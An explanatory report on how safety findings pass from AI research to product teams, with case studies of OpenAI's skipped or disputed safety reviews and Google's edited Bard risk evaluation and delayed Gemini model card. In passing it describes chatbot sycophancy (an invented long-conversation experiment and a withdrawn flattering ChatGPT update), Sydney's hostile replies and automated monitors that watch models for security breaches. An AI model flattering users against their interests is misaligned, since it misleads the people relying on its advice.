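# How safety knowledge moves, or fails to move, from AI research to product teams

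## How a safety finding is supposed to reach a launch decision

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) usually have both a safety research team and a product team. The safety research team studies how AI systems can cause harm or misbehave, and how to prevent it. The product team builds, ships and maintains what customers use, and its managers usually judge it by usage, revenue or delivery dates. The researchers' findings protect customers only if they change what the product team ships.

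When a company releases a harmful product, sometimes it did not know of the risk, and sometimes somebody warned the people in charge and they released it anyway. Outsiders often assume that the company did not know. Better communication would not solve the problem if executives heard the warning and overruled it. This distinction matters most at companies whose AI products reach very large numbers of people, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Microsoft (Copilot), Anthropic (Claude) and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

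### Who does what

The model is the trained program that produces the answers, and the product is the app around it, including the settings, memory and filters. Different teams often build the model and the product.

Policy staff write the rules on what a model may say and what customers may do with it. Lawyers work out what the law requires. At OpenAI, the legal function oversees changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which the company published in May to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules. Security staff protect the models from theft and the company's network from intruders, and lately also guard against the models themselves. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an automated monitor that pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary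 during training or testing. The company expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Executives set priorities, settle disputes between teams and decide on release.

Some jobs exist to connect research, policy and product teams. SiliconANGLE (2025) described OpenAI's head of preparedness, who oversees tests for the most dangerous capabilities, as working across all three. The company wanted someone who could turn research findings into working controls.

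### An invented finding, from experiment to monitoring

Suppose a safety researcher suspects that her company's chatbot gives worse advice in long conversations than in short ones. This example and its figures are invented.

A researcher writes 300 questions about debts, medicines and family quarrels, each with an answer that experts consider sound. She puts every question to a chatbot first as the opening message, and then again after sixty messages in which a simulated user has grown friendly and hinted at the answer he wants. Graders who don't know which replies are which find poor advice in 5% of the early replies and 18% of the late ones. When she repeats the long version with neutral small talk and no hints, the figure is 8%. Length alone seems to cause a small part of the increase. Most of it comes from sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of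 truth or their interests.

Her report is twelve pages long, which suits a colleague who wants to check the method. But the head of the product team wants to know how many customers have conversations this long, what would fix the problem, and what the fix would cost. The researcher may not be able to answer, because the product team holds the usage data. This step, in which a finding passes from the people who made it to the people who must act on it, is called the handoff.

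The report also describes a single version of the chatbot, which the company will soon replace. To keep the finding useful, somebody has to build a test that staff can run on every new version. The test needs a fixed set of long conversations, a scoring method and an owner who repairs it when it breaks. The company must then decide what happens when a version scores badly. Failing a launch-blocking test stops the release, while staff only track the results of other tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) includes both kinds. The model had to meet launch thresholds on child safety. For the automated tests of general content safety, the card gives only the percentage change from an earlier model, with no pass mark. Google DeepMind's staff checked by hand the results that had worsened and judged them overwhelmingly to be false alarms or "not egregious".

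In the invented company, the long-conversation test is only tracked. A new version that gives poor advice in 16% of the long conversations comes up for launch review, the formal check that a model or feature must pass before release. The product team has a possible fix, in which the software repeats the chatbot's original instructions to it every twenty messages. This lowers the figure to 9%. But the team also ran an A/B test, which compares the behaviour of users who get a new version with that of the rest, and found that users with the fix spent 3% less time in the app.

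An executive now has to decide whether to hold the release until the fix is ready for everyone, ship without it and promise a repair, or apply it only to conversations about health and money. More than one of these choices is defensible, depending on how much harm the poor answers do. Anyone who later reconstructs the decision will mainly need to know whether she saw the 16% figure and understood it.

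After release, staff sample long conversations, read complaints and rerun the test whenever an engineer changes the model or the fix. What they find can start new research. In *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024), Google DeepMind researchers name foresight and monitoring of real incidents as their two ways of finding risks. OpenAI's governance framework lists automated monitoring, employee escalation, user feedback and notices from regulators or the press as ways to detect an incident. Staff must then look for the root cause, but OpenAI promises a written retrospective only "if needed".

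### The channels

Launch reviews are the channel with the most direct control over a release. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes separate reviews for models and for the applications that use them. A forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, while central risk experts and several application-focused forums review product launches. Both sets of reviewers could miss the hypothetical finding. A model may do well on single questions and cause trouble only when an application team lets conversations run for weeks, so each set could reasonably assume the problem is the other's responsibility. Reviewers also depend on the information others give them.

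Red-team reports come from people the company asks to make a system misbehave before release, so that others can fix the faults. Google says its Content Adversarial Red Team ran more than 350 exercises in 2025. Google DeepMind says specialists outside the model development team manually red-teamed Gemini 3.5 Flash and passed "high-level findings" back to the model team. Working outside the development team makes it easier to report bad news, but detail can be lost. An engineer who learns only that advice gets worse in long chats may be unable to reproduce the fault.

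System cards and model cards are published documents that describe a product's or model's intended use, test results and known risks. Researchers at Google first proposed the format. Outsiders can hold a company to what its card says, and compiling the card requires somebody to collect the results. A card tends to come late for a launch decision, since companies generally publish it with the release. It may also lack detail. For example, Google DeepMind refers readers to an earlier model's card for the known limitations of Gemini 3.5 Flash.

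A safety framework is a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when it finds them. These frameworks contain some of the most exact public accounts of who makes launch decisions. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such frameworks, including all five companies named above. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, says in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the frameworks have served as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union.

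Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff compile automated test results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, whose members are appointed by company leadership for one-year terms. The group can ask for deeper tests, recommend release or recommend stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can make it without the group's participation. The board of directors can reverse that decision, and its safety committee can delay a major release until concerns are resolved (OpenAI, 2025). The process can be quick. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, based on expert assessments and test results from the preceding few days, the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities in an upcoming model, Astra.

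Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts draft a Risk Report, colleagues look for gaps in it, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They then send the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose, the board and the trust must approve it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) details the steps from identifying a risk to accepting it, but its short governance section names no person or body that makes the final decision.

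These frameworks would probably do little to bring the invented finding into a launch decision, because they deal with extreme harm. OpenAI tracks capabilities whose risks are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. In the second version of its framework, it stopped tracking persuasion and now handles it elsewhere. Its governance framework gives more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident as examples of the scale of harm it covers. Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risks and handles other concerns through its usage policy and its research on social impacts. Slightly worse advice, spread over millions of conversations, may do a great deal of harm without meeting such definitions. Addressing that harm then depends on ordinary product review, and companies publish less about how that works. OpenAI described its pre-release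 checks in 2025, after it withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users.

Safety knowledge also moves with people. A researcher who joins a product team knows about the failed experiments and private doubts that her report left out, and she is there when someone proposes to remove a safeguard. Companies and their critics disagree about whether to organise safety work this way, and some companies have changed their own practice. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported that one executive would take charge of both research and safety teams. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), drawing on Financial Times reporting, gives arguments for and against a related change. Warnings can pile up unread in a central risk team, and specialists who sit with the engineers are closer to the systems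 they assess. But once the specialists are dispersed, no team sees the whole picture, and people inside the groups that ship the product make the judgement. OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team, but does not dispute that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate areas of risk.

The last channel is a direct warning to executives. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, gives them a choice of recipients, promises to protect them from retaliation, and updates the board on the reports every quarter. Any OpenAI employee can raise concerns about violations of the Preparedness Framework or how the company carries it out. Both procedures suit reports of broken rules, but the researcher in the example has found a risk that no rule covers. She may have to write to an executive and hope for an answer, and how far her message gets will depend a good deal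 on her standing.

### Five points of loss

The following five labels are this report's own way of marking where safety knowledge fails to get from research to product teams. People in the industry do not use them as a set.

- Not converted: the finding never becomes a test, rule or safeguard. Colleagues praise the researcher's report, and the next version ships without a long-conversation test.
- Not delivered: the finding does not reach those who decide. The chatbot fails the test, but the summary for the launch review contains only an average over all tests.
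- Outweighed: the finding reaches them and loses to a date, a metric or another judgement. The executive sees the 16%, considers the 3% loss of use, and ships without the fix.
- Bypassed: the review does not take place. The product team classes the new version as a minor update, and minor updates skip review.
- Not kept: staff leave or a safeguard lapses. The owner of the test changes jobs and nobody repairs it, or an engineer removes the fix to save computing costs.

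Only "outweighed" means that the decision-makers knew about the risk. They may still have been right to launch, since every product ships with some known faults. Executives may bypass a review because they don't know about the risk, or because they know what the reviewers would find. More than one label can apply to the same case. For example, a company that never builds the test has failed to convert the finding, and if an executive then ships despite the researcher's warning, the finding has also been outweighed.

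### What each kind of evidence can show

Published frameworks and policies show what a company intends, but checking whether staff followed the procedure on a given day requires other records.

A postmortem is an organisation's written account of what went wrong and why. Its writers can consult logs, test scores and colleagues that outsiders can't, so it is often the best source on the order of events and on which checks existed. But they also choose what to leave out, and they know that customers, regulators and opposing lawyers will read it, so an admission against the company's interest deserves more trust than a claim that the problem is now solved.

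Sworn testimony can establish what a named person knew and when. Lying under oath is a crime, and in court the other side can compare the witness's answers with emails from the time. But witnesses answer the questions that lawyers or legislators ask, often years later and with a stake in the outcome. Internal documents do not depend on a witness's memory. They can show that someone sent an executive a written warning, but not that the executive read it, and whoever releases the documents may withhold the reply.

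Anonymous accounts can reveal disputes that a company would never publish. But readers cannot judge how close the source was to the decision or what grievance the source may have, so agreement between independent sources matters a lot. Retelling these accounts also introduces errors. TNW published its article on OpenAI's preparedness team without asking the company for comment, then later added the company's denial and acknowledged that it should have asked.

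Interview studies of practitioners at many companies can reveal obstacles that recur across workplaces, but they are weak evidence about any single release. Participants usually speak on condition that neither they nor their employers are identifiable, which makes their accounts hard to check, and people with frustrations to report may be more likely to volunteer.

All these sources cover failures far more often than quiet successes. If the executive in the example holds the release for two weeks and the fix works, no customer sues and no journalist hears of it. Companies that publish a lot or face lawsuits are also over-represented, and a company that does neither can look better than it is because outsiders know little about it. Known cases can show how findings get lost, but not what share of them companies lose.

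## OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI and Microsoft created the Deployment Safety Board to jointly review OpenAI's most capable models before the public could use them. Microsoft had worked with OpenAI since 2019 and built OpenAI's models into its own products, so either company could release a new model.

OpenAI also had a board of directors, which governed the non-profit at the top of the company, oversaw management and could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors depended on the company's leaders to tell them what the safety board, which judged models, had approved.

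### What needed approval

Microsoft (2023) described the arrangement to the British government before an international summit on AI safety. Microsoft and OpenAI set up the safety board's procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. A model that crossed a threshold needed a review before its first release or its use in another product, such as Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Staff documented how they had identified, measured and reduced risks, and included red-team results and outside evaluations where appropriate. The review also covered what the model could do, since its developers might not know. Microsoft then separately reviewed the finished product, where engineers could add further safeguards.

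Microsoft did not name the safety board's members or say how many came from each company, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's members had the power to stop a Microsoft launch.

Two former insiders had reservations about the safety board's reviews. Helen Toner, an AI policy specialist who was an OpenAI director until late 2023, said in a deposition that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test for safety. She said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field, in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. The NZ Herald reported in 2024 that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the company's safety procedures, including the board's reviews, rarely slowed anything down.

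### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the public evidence about the safety board comes from a lawsuit and a magazine investigation. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, sued in 2024. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), he accused Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's non-profit mission. Musk v. Altman went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Jurors heard sworn testimony, both in person and in recorded depositions.

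Musk's lawyers chose their questions to show that Altman was dishonest, and several of the witnesses had tried to remove him in 2023. The central dispute was whether OpenAI's leaders had abandoned its charitable purpose, so a verdict would not settle whether a particular model had passed its safety review.

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published the investigation in The New Yorker in April 2026. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, they drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, including memos by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. They used both named and anonymous sources.

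### Microsoft's test in India

In 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft tried an early version of the model on Bing users in India. Rosie Campbell testified that the safety board had not yet evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Campbell had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do anything a person can.

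The public learned of the test slowly. In February 2023 a New York Times journalist described a disturbing conversation with the new Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney. Reporters then found older complaints, including a post on Microsoft's support forum, dated 23 November 2022, in which a user in India reported that Sydney had written "you are irrelevant and doomed" (Fortune, 2023). Fortune could not confirm that the exchange was genuine, and a forum post can't show which model wrote the replies. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models".

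In 2024 Kokotajlo said publicly that some OpenAI staff believed the Indian test had included GPT-4. He was partly repeating what others had told him, and Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied the claim, as Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted at the time. According to Madhyamam, Microsoft later withdrew its denial and confirmed the test. A company has little reason to withdraw a true denial, so this confirmation, together with Campbell's sworn account, makes the missed review one of the better-established facts in the dispute.

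OpenAI's directors seem to have found out by chance. Farrow and Marantz reported that Altman briefed the directors for many hours in December 2022 without mentioning India. As Tasha McCauley, a director and technology entrepreneur, left the meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach". The passage, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*, does not identify the employee. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, said on the record that the required review "just was kind of completely ignored".

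McCauley's sworn testimony supports the main point. Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* prints extracts from her deposition, in which a lawyer listed incidents and asked whether each had contributed to the directors' decision to fire Altman in November 2023. She answered yes for his failure to disclose that a GPT-4 test had gone ahead in India without joint review. Her one-word answer does not show when Altman learned of the test, which affects how much blame he deserves for not mentioning it.

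OpenAI had reportedly advised Microsoft against the test. *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing's bizarre AI responses* (Warren) relayed a similar Wall Street Journal claim that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to move slowly in adding GPT-4 to Bing. If both reports are right, Microsoft heard OpenAI's concerns before OpenAI's directors did.

### Three features and a request for documents

At the same December meeting, Altman assured the directors that the safety reviewers had approved several features of the forthcoming GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and, according to Farrow and Marantz, found that the reviewers had not approved the most controversial features. One let customers fine-tune the model, or train it further for a particular task. Another deployed it as a personal assistant.

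In McCauley's sworn deposition, a lawyer asked whether the directors' reasons for firing Altman included his statement that the safety board had approved all "three enhancements" to GPT-4. "Yes, that was a factor," she replied. The account of what Toner found in the files, however, comes from the magazine's reporting.

The two accounts are consistent, but they don't prove that Altman knew his statement was wrong. He might have mistaken a review in progress for a finished one. Either way, his statement gave the directors responsible for oversight a false picture of which features had passed review, and they would have kept it if Toner had accepted a spoken summary.

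Toner testified that she was used to the directors "not being very informed about things". She had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley told the court that the directors had little confidence that the information they received let them make informed decisions.

### The model that supposedly needed no review

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, gave the most detailed sworn account of an attempt to skip the safety board. She testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she said no.

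Peters, in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reported that Murati then asked Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and confirmed that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure that the model went through the safety board.

Steven Molo, one of Musk's lawyers, contended instead that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 version of GPT-4, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Peters does not name the model in Murati's account, but McCauley's deposition links the disputed legal advice to GPT-4 Turbo, so both accounts very probably concern the same release. Murati's version, in which the review took place, is better supported because she dealt with the matter herself and testified under oath, whereas a lawyer's contention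 is not evidence.

Murati's account of Altman's words has less independent support than the number of witnesses suggests. Three people gave sworn evidence about the episode, but two of them, Sutskever and McCauley, relied on material from others. Sutskever, who was a director as well as chief scientist, had sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. One section covered what Altman had told Murati about Kwon's opinion. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, he testified that all the screenshots in that section came from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". McCauley also relied on screenshots.

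A Slack message offers some independent support. Farrow and Marantz, who had read the memos, quoted Kwon's reply to Murati, in which he said he was "confused where sam got that impression". An OpenAI representative told them the matter was "not a big deal".

There is reason to doubt Murati's account of Altman's firing, because she supplied much of the material against him, then signed the staff letter calling for his return, and now runs a competing company. Field reported in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that Toner complained Murati had waited "to see which way the wind would blow". There is less reason to doubt her account of the GPT-4 Turbo episode, because Kwon's message from the time agrees with it.

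On 12 May 2026, Altman testified under questioning by one of Musk's lawyers. He rejected descriptions of him as dishonest and said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) also reported that Toner had testified that the directors acted on "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause. Taken alone, the GPT-4 Turbo episode would be explained by an honest misunderstanding between Altman and Kwon. That explanation is less convincing alongside the disputed approvals of December 2022, because in both cases Altman's mistake would have made a review look unnecessary or already complete.

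Whatever Altman believed, the safeguard worked this time because Murati checked his claim. A busier executive, or one less willing to question the chief executive, might have taken his word.

### GPT-4o and a week of testing

By the time OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it was also testing models for the most serious dangers under its Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI introduced the plan, The Edge Singapore wrote that a preparedness team would report on this work to the Safety Advisory Group every month.

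The dispute over GPT-4o concerned the time allowed for these tests. OpenAI employees who spoke anonymously said that staff had squeezed the tests into about a week to meet a launch date. The main account of the launch, which the Sun Journal carried, also included a company representative's reply that the preparedness team had the full support of top executives. The representative said that they had known time was short and had agreed on a "fallback plan". If the tests found something alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested.

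This was a sensible precaution because a bad result did not have to force executives to choose between releasing an unsafe model and cancelling the launch. But the plan could help only if the testers could find the problem within a week. The employees complained about the time allowed, rather than about a specific danger that executives had ignored.

OpenAI hired 50 academics and other experts to test GPT-4 over six months, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023). One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, connected the model to scientific papers and other sources and used it to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. By 2025, evaluators sometimes had less than a week to test new OpenAI models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, which cited the Financial Times. One unnamed current tester called the practice "reckless".

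Comparing the six months with the week is somewhat unfair, because the two periods covered different work. Staff can run a fixed set of tests quickly once they have built it, and a team that has tested earlier versions can build on that work. But White's discovery depended on an expert having time to think of something no one had put on a list, and teams are most likely to drop this sort of work when the schedule is tight.

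Such tests also cover only the dangers their designers have in mind. OpenAI's tests for catastrophic abilities would not have been designed to detect the flattery that led the company to withdraw an update to the same model in April 2025.

### The closing of two safety teams

OpenAI lost two groups of safety researchers in 2024. It had announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to prevent existential risks from far more advanced AI. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told Farrow and Marantz that it received between 1% and 2%. Researchers also believed that OpenAI kept its better hardware for profitable work, which the company disputes. When Leike complained, Murati told him to stop pressing the point because the promise had never been realistic.

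Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure the day after it launched GPT-4o. OpenAI then moved the team's work to other parts of the company. Later that year, it dissolved Campbell's AGI Readiness team. Its members could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but Campbell testified that she saw no openings for the work she wanted to do, and she left.

Neither team ran the launch reviews, and their closing does not show that any particular finding was lost. Staff who moved to other groups could take what they knew with them. Those who resigned could no longer argue inside the company for acting on it, so OpenAI probably lost some of this knowledge. OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to accept that, in her "speculative opinion", the company's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

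### Did the precedent matter more than the release?

Campbell told the court that the model in the Indian test had not posed a huge risk. She objected because she thought OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", with procedures that people reliably follow.

Her concession may be too generous. A review is partly meant to find out what a model can do, so a team that skips it doesn't yet know that the risk is small. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk's side, similarly said of GPT-4 Turbo that directors could not accept a skipped review even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer charged $1,500 an hour, and his opinion assumed Molo's version of events, which Murati's testimony undercuts. But the principle doesn't depend on that version. If a product team may skip the review whenever it considers a model harmless,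 the people with the strongest reason to launch also decide whether anyone checks their work.

The missed review may also have deprived the companies of useful information. If the complaints from India did concern an early GPT-4, reviewers could have studied them months before Microsoft opened the new Bing to users elsewhere. They might have missed the problem anyway. Microsoft says experts ran numerous rounds of red-teaming on the new Bing chatbot before its limited preview, but it still behaved strangely with users. Microsoft's later list of safeguards includes a limit on exchanges per session, to stop conversations from drifting.

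thezvi goes further and argues that the Indian test did permanent damage by putting the idea of Sydney into the data from which later models learn. It is hard to pin this on the test itself. Sydney became famous through the wider preview in February 2023, and articles about that episode probably account for far more of the relevant text than a few posts on a support forum.

Campbell's argument has mixed support as a prediction. If one skipped review had taught people that the rule was optional, later reviews should have become easier to avoid. Altman's alleged statement about GPT-4 Turbo fits this pattern, but Murati still sent the model to the safety board, and OpenAI still tested GPT-4o. Competition and commercial pressure could explain the haste in 2023 and 2024 even if the skipped review in India had no influence. Her argument is more convincing as a rule that companies should practise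 their procedure on models that are probably safe, because they won't know in advance which one isn't.

### Bypassed in India, outweighed in 2024

In India, Microsoft bypassed the launch review by giving users access to the model before the safety board could approve or reject it. Better test results would have made no difference because the reviewers had no chance to use them. A technical lock that prevented Microsoft from running a new model for the public until the safety board signed off might have helped. Separately, news of the missed review did not reach the directors, which a duty to report every missed review to them would have addressed.

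In 2024 OpenAI's leaders put the May launch date ahead of the safety concern. They knew that the testers were short of time and had agreed on a fallback plan for that reason. They may have judged the risk correctly, but more reports from the safety staff would not have changed the schedule unless someone who read them was willing and able to move the launch.

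## Written risk assessments at Google: Bard in 2023 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025

The disputes at Google concern what reviewers wrote, who changed it, and when anyone outside the company could read it, whereas most of those at OpenAI were about whether a review had taken place. Google's researchers had designed two well-known documents for recording the risks of AI products, so readers can compare the company's practice with its researchers' advice.

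### Model cards and internal audits

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- to two-page record with each trained model they release, so that people could learn about the model's faults before relying on it. Until then, people had often discovered a model's faults when it failed them. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face-recognition systems could not detect her face, and then helped show that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

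The card's nine sections cover the model's basic details, its intended and unsuitable uses, the factors that may change its performance (such as a person's age or skin type), the metrics its developers chose, the test data, the training data, the results for each group of people, ethical considerations, and caveats. Mitchell and colleagues intended the card for many readers, including engineers who build products on the model, organisations deciding whether to adopt it, policymakers, and people seeking a remedy for harm caused by its mistakes.

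The template also predates today's chatbots. Its two worked examples are a model that detects smiles and one that detects toxic comments. According to *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for reporting tests of general-purpose models, the template has no dedicated place for safety evaluations and risk assessments. A company could therefore fill in every section and still leave out its tests for dangerous capabilities.

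An internal audit comes earlier than a model card. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, most of whom worked at Google, described an audit that a company's own staff carry out during development and finish before launch. It has five stages:

- Scoping: the product team supplies its requirements and the principles the product should meet. The auditors write an ethical review and an assessment of the product's effects on society.
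- Mapping: the auditors record who is responsible for what, interview engineers, and start a list of ways the product could fail.
- Artifact collection: the product team hands over model cards and records of its data, and the auditors check for gaps.
- Testing: the auditors try to make the product fail, and rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.
- Reflection: the auditors complete the risk analysis and write a summary report. With the engineers, they also draw up a plan to reduce the risks.

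The auditors present their findings to the company's leaders and the product team, who can still change or abandon the product. Raji and colleagues illustrated this with two invented projects. In the first, a photo booth takes a picture when the customer smiles, and the audit finds that it may not work for autistic people or people from cultures with different norms about smiling. The engineers can retrain the model on more varied data. In the second, a tool screens reports of child abuse, and the company might cancel it because a mistake could break up a family or leave a child in danger.

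All the paperwork goes into a "design history file", an idea taken from the medical device industry, so that someone can later reconstruct the main decisions. Raji and colleagues acknowledged that internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit, and that an audit can turn into reputation management. They did not settle what test result is good enough for a launch or how a company should choose which products to audit.

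Both gaps mattered at Google. Two employees told Bloomberg in 2023 that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, with exceptions that included Google Cloud's products and research in sensitive areas such as biometrics. Bloomberg's investigation, which Insurance Journal reprinted as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), also described the departure of Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, who had helped to write both papers. They led Google's ethical AI team until the company pushed them out in the winter of 2020–21, during a dispute over their research.

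### The Bard evaluation

Bloomberg relied on 18 current and former Google workers and on internal documents. A similar New York Times investigation, which Communications Today reprinted as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, relied on 15 current and former employees of Microsoft and Google, and on documents and a recording.

In 2020 Google judged an earlier chatbot, Meena, too risky to release. Its leaders became more willing to take risks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told a council of research and safety executives that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was pushing hard for a release. Jen Gennai, who directed the Responsible Innovation group and attended the meeting, recalled Walker's message in a recording as "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." She added that some executives had said they would maintain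 safety standards.

That December, while Google's leaders were demanding speed, Gennai told her group that it might have to compromise. Google scored products on their readiness for release, and still required 100% in areas such as child safety. On fairness, she said, a product might launch at "80, 85 percent, or something."

In February 2023 a Google employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong. Shortly before the launch, Google asked employees to test it. One called it "a pathological liar". Another said its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third thought its answers on scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. These comments show that the faults were easy to find, but not how often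 Bard failed. Other staff thought Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

In March, two reviewers from Gennai's group submitted a formal risk evaluation that recommended blocking Bard's release, because they believed Bard was not ready despite its safeguards. Two people familiar with the process told The New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. People who spoke to Bloomberg said she overruled the evaluation. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

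Gennai gave a different account. She told The New York Times that Bard was an experiment, so it was not the reviewers' place to say whether it should go ahead. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She said she sent the analysis, including the risks she had added, to senior leaders in product, research and business, who "determined it was appropriate to move forward for a limited experimental launch", with continued training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

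Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these debates, and that responsible AI remained a top priority. Elizabeth Reid, a Google vice president, later testified in the US government's antitrust case that the company had not rushed Bard out to beat Microsoft. Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?* scoffed at this. John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, said Google had hesitated because it didn't think the technology was ready for a product, according to ITPro's *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered*. His remark supports the view that Google's willingness to take risks changed, but gives little information about how the company handled the reviewers' evaluation.

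The two accounts of the edit are partly compatible, since Gennai could have added risks to the document and also removed the reviewers' conclusion. She doesn't deny removing it in either statement, and her explanation that the reviewers should not have given one suggests that she did. The accounts differ more on how severe the risks were. The reviewers may have overstated some dangers, in which case a senior colleague was right to correct them. Google hasn't published either version of the document, so outsiders can't judge the corrections.

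Gennai's rule has some merit, because reviewers study risks, while executives also have to consider the benefits and answer for the result. But executives can keep the final decision and still hear the reviewers' opinion. If they see only a list of hazards, they don't learn that two people whose job was to examine Bard thought the company should not release it. Google could have attached the original evaluation and noted who made each change and why. A design history file of the kind Raji and colleagues proposed would have kept that record.

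### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing card

Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders thought people might forgive a product's shortcomings if the company called it an "experiment," as it did with Bard. In 2025, Google used a similar word to explain why a safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro was missing.

On 25 March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental available to anyone, free of charge, without publishing information about safety tests. On 3 April, Gemini's head of product told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the company considered this an "experimental" release. The model was nonetheless open to the public, and Google had promoted it as its most capable yet. Both dates come from *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, which presents the campaign group PauseAI's case against the company, but Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) also described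 a launch in late March without a card.

Google's first *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. The card was six pages long, and Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI, called its safety information "meager" in Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*. According to Dataconomy's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025), two other specialists, Peter Wildeford and Thomas Woodside, were also disappointed and noted that Google had not mentioned its Frontier Safety Framework. The omission was odd because Google had revised the framework only seven weeks before the release (version history, Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page). In the card, Google promised a report on dangerous capabilities "coming soon" and a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available.

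By 9 May Google had added the results to the model's card. Its framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without further safeguards, and lower alert thresholds that serve as early warnings. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but no critical level. In one set of cybersecurity challenges, the March version solved 6 of 8 easy problems, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. Google said it was responding by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards.

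Google may still have assessed the model internally before releasing it. According to the updated card, Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed test results from evaluators outside the development team and "made release decisions". The evaluators kept their prompts from the developers so that the model would not become fitted to the tests, which is a good reason to withhold knowledge from a product team.

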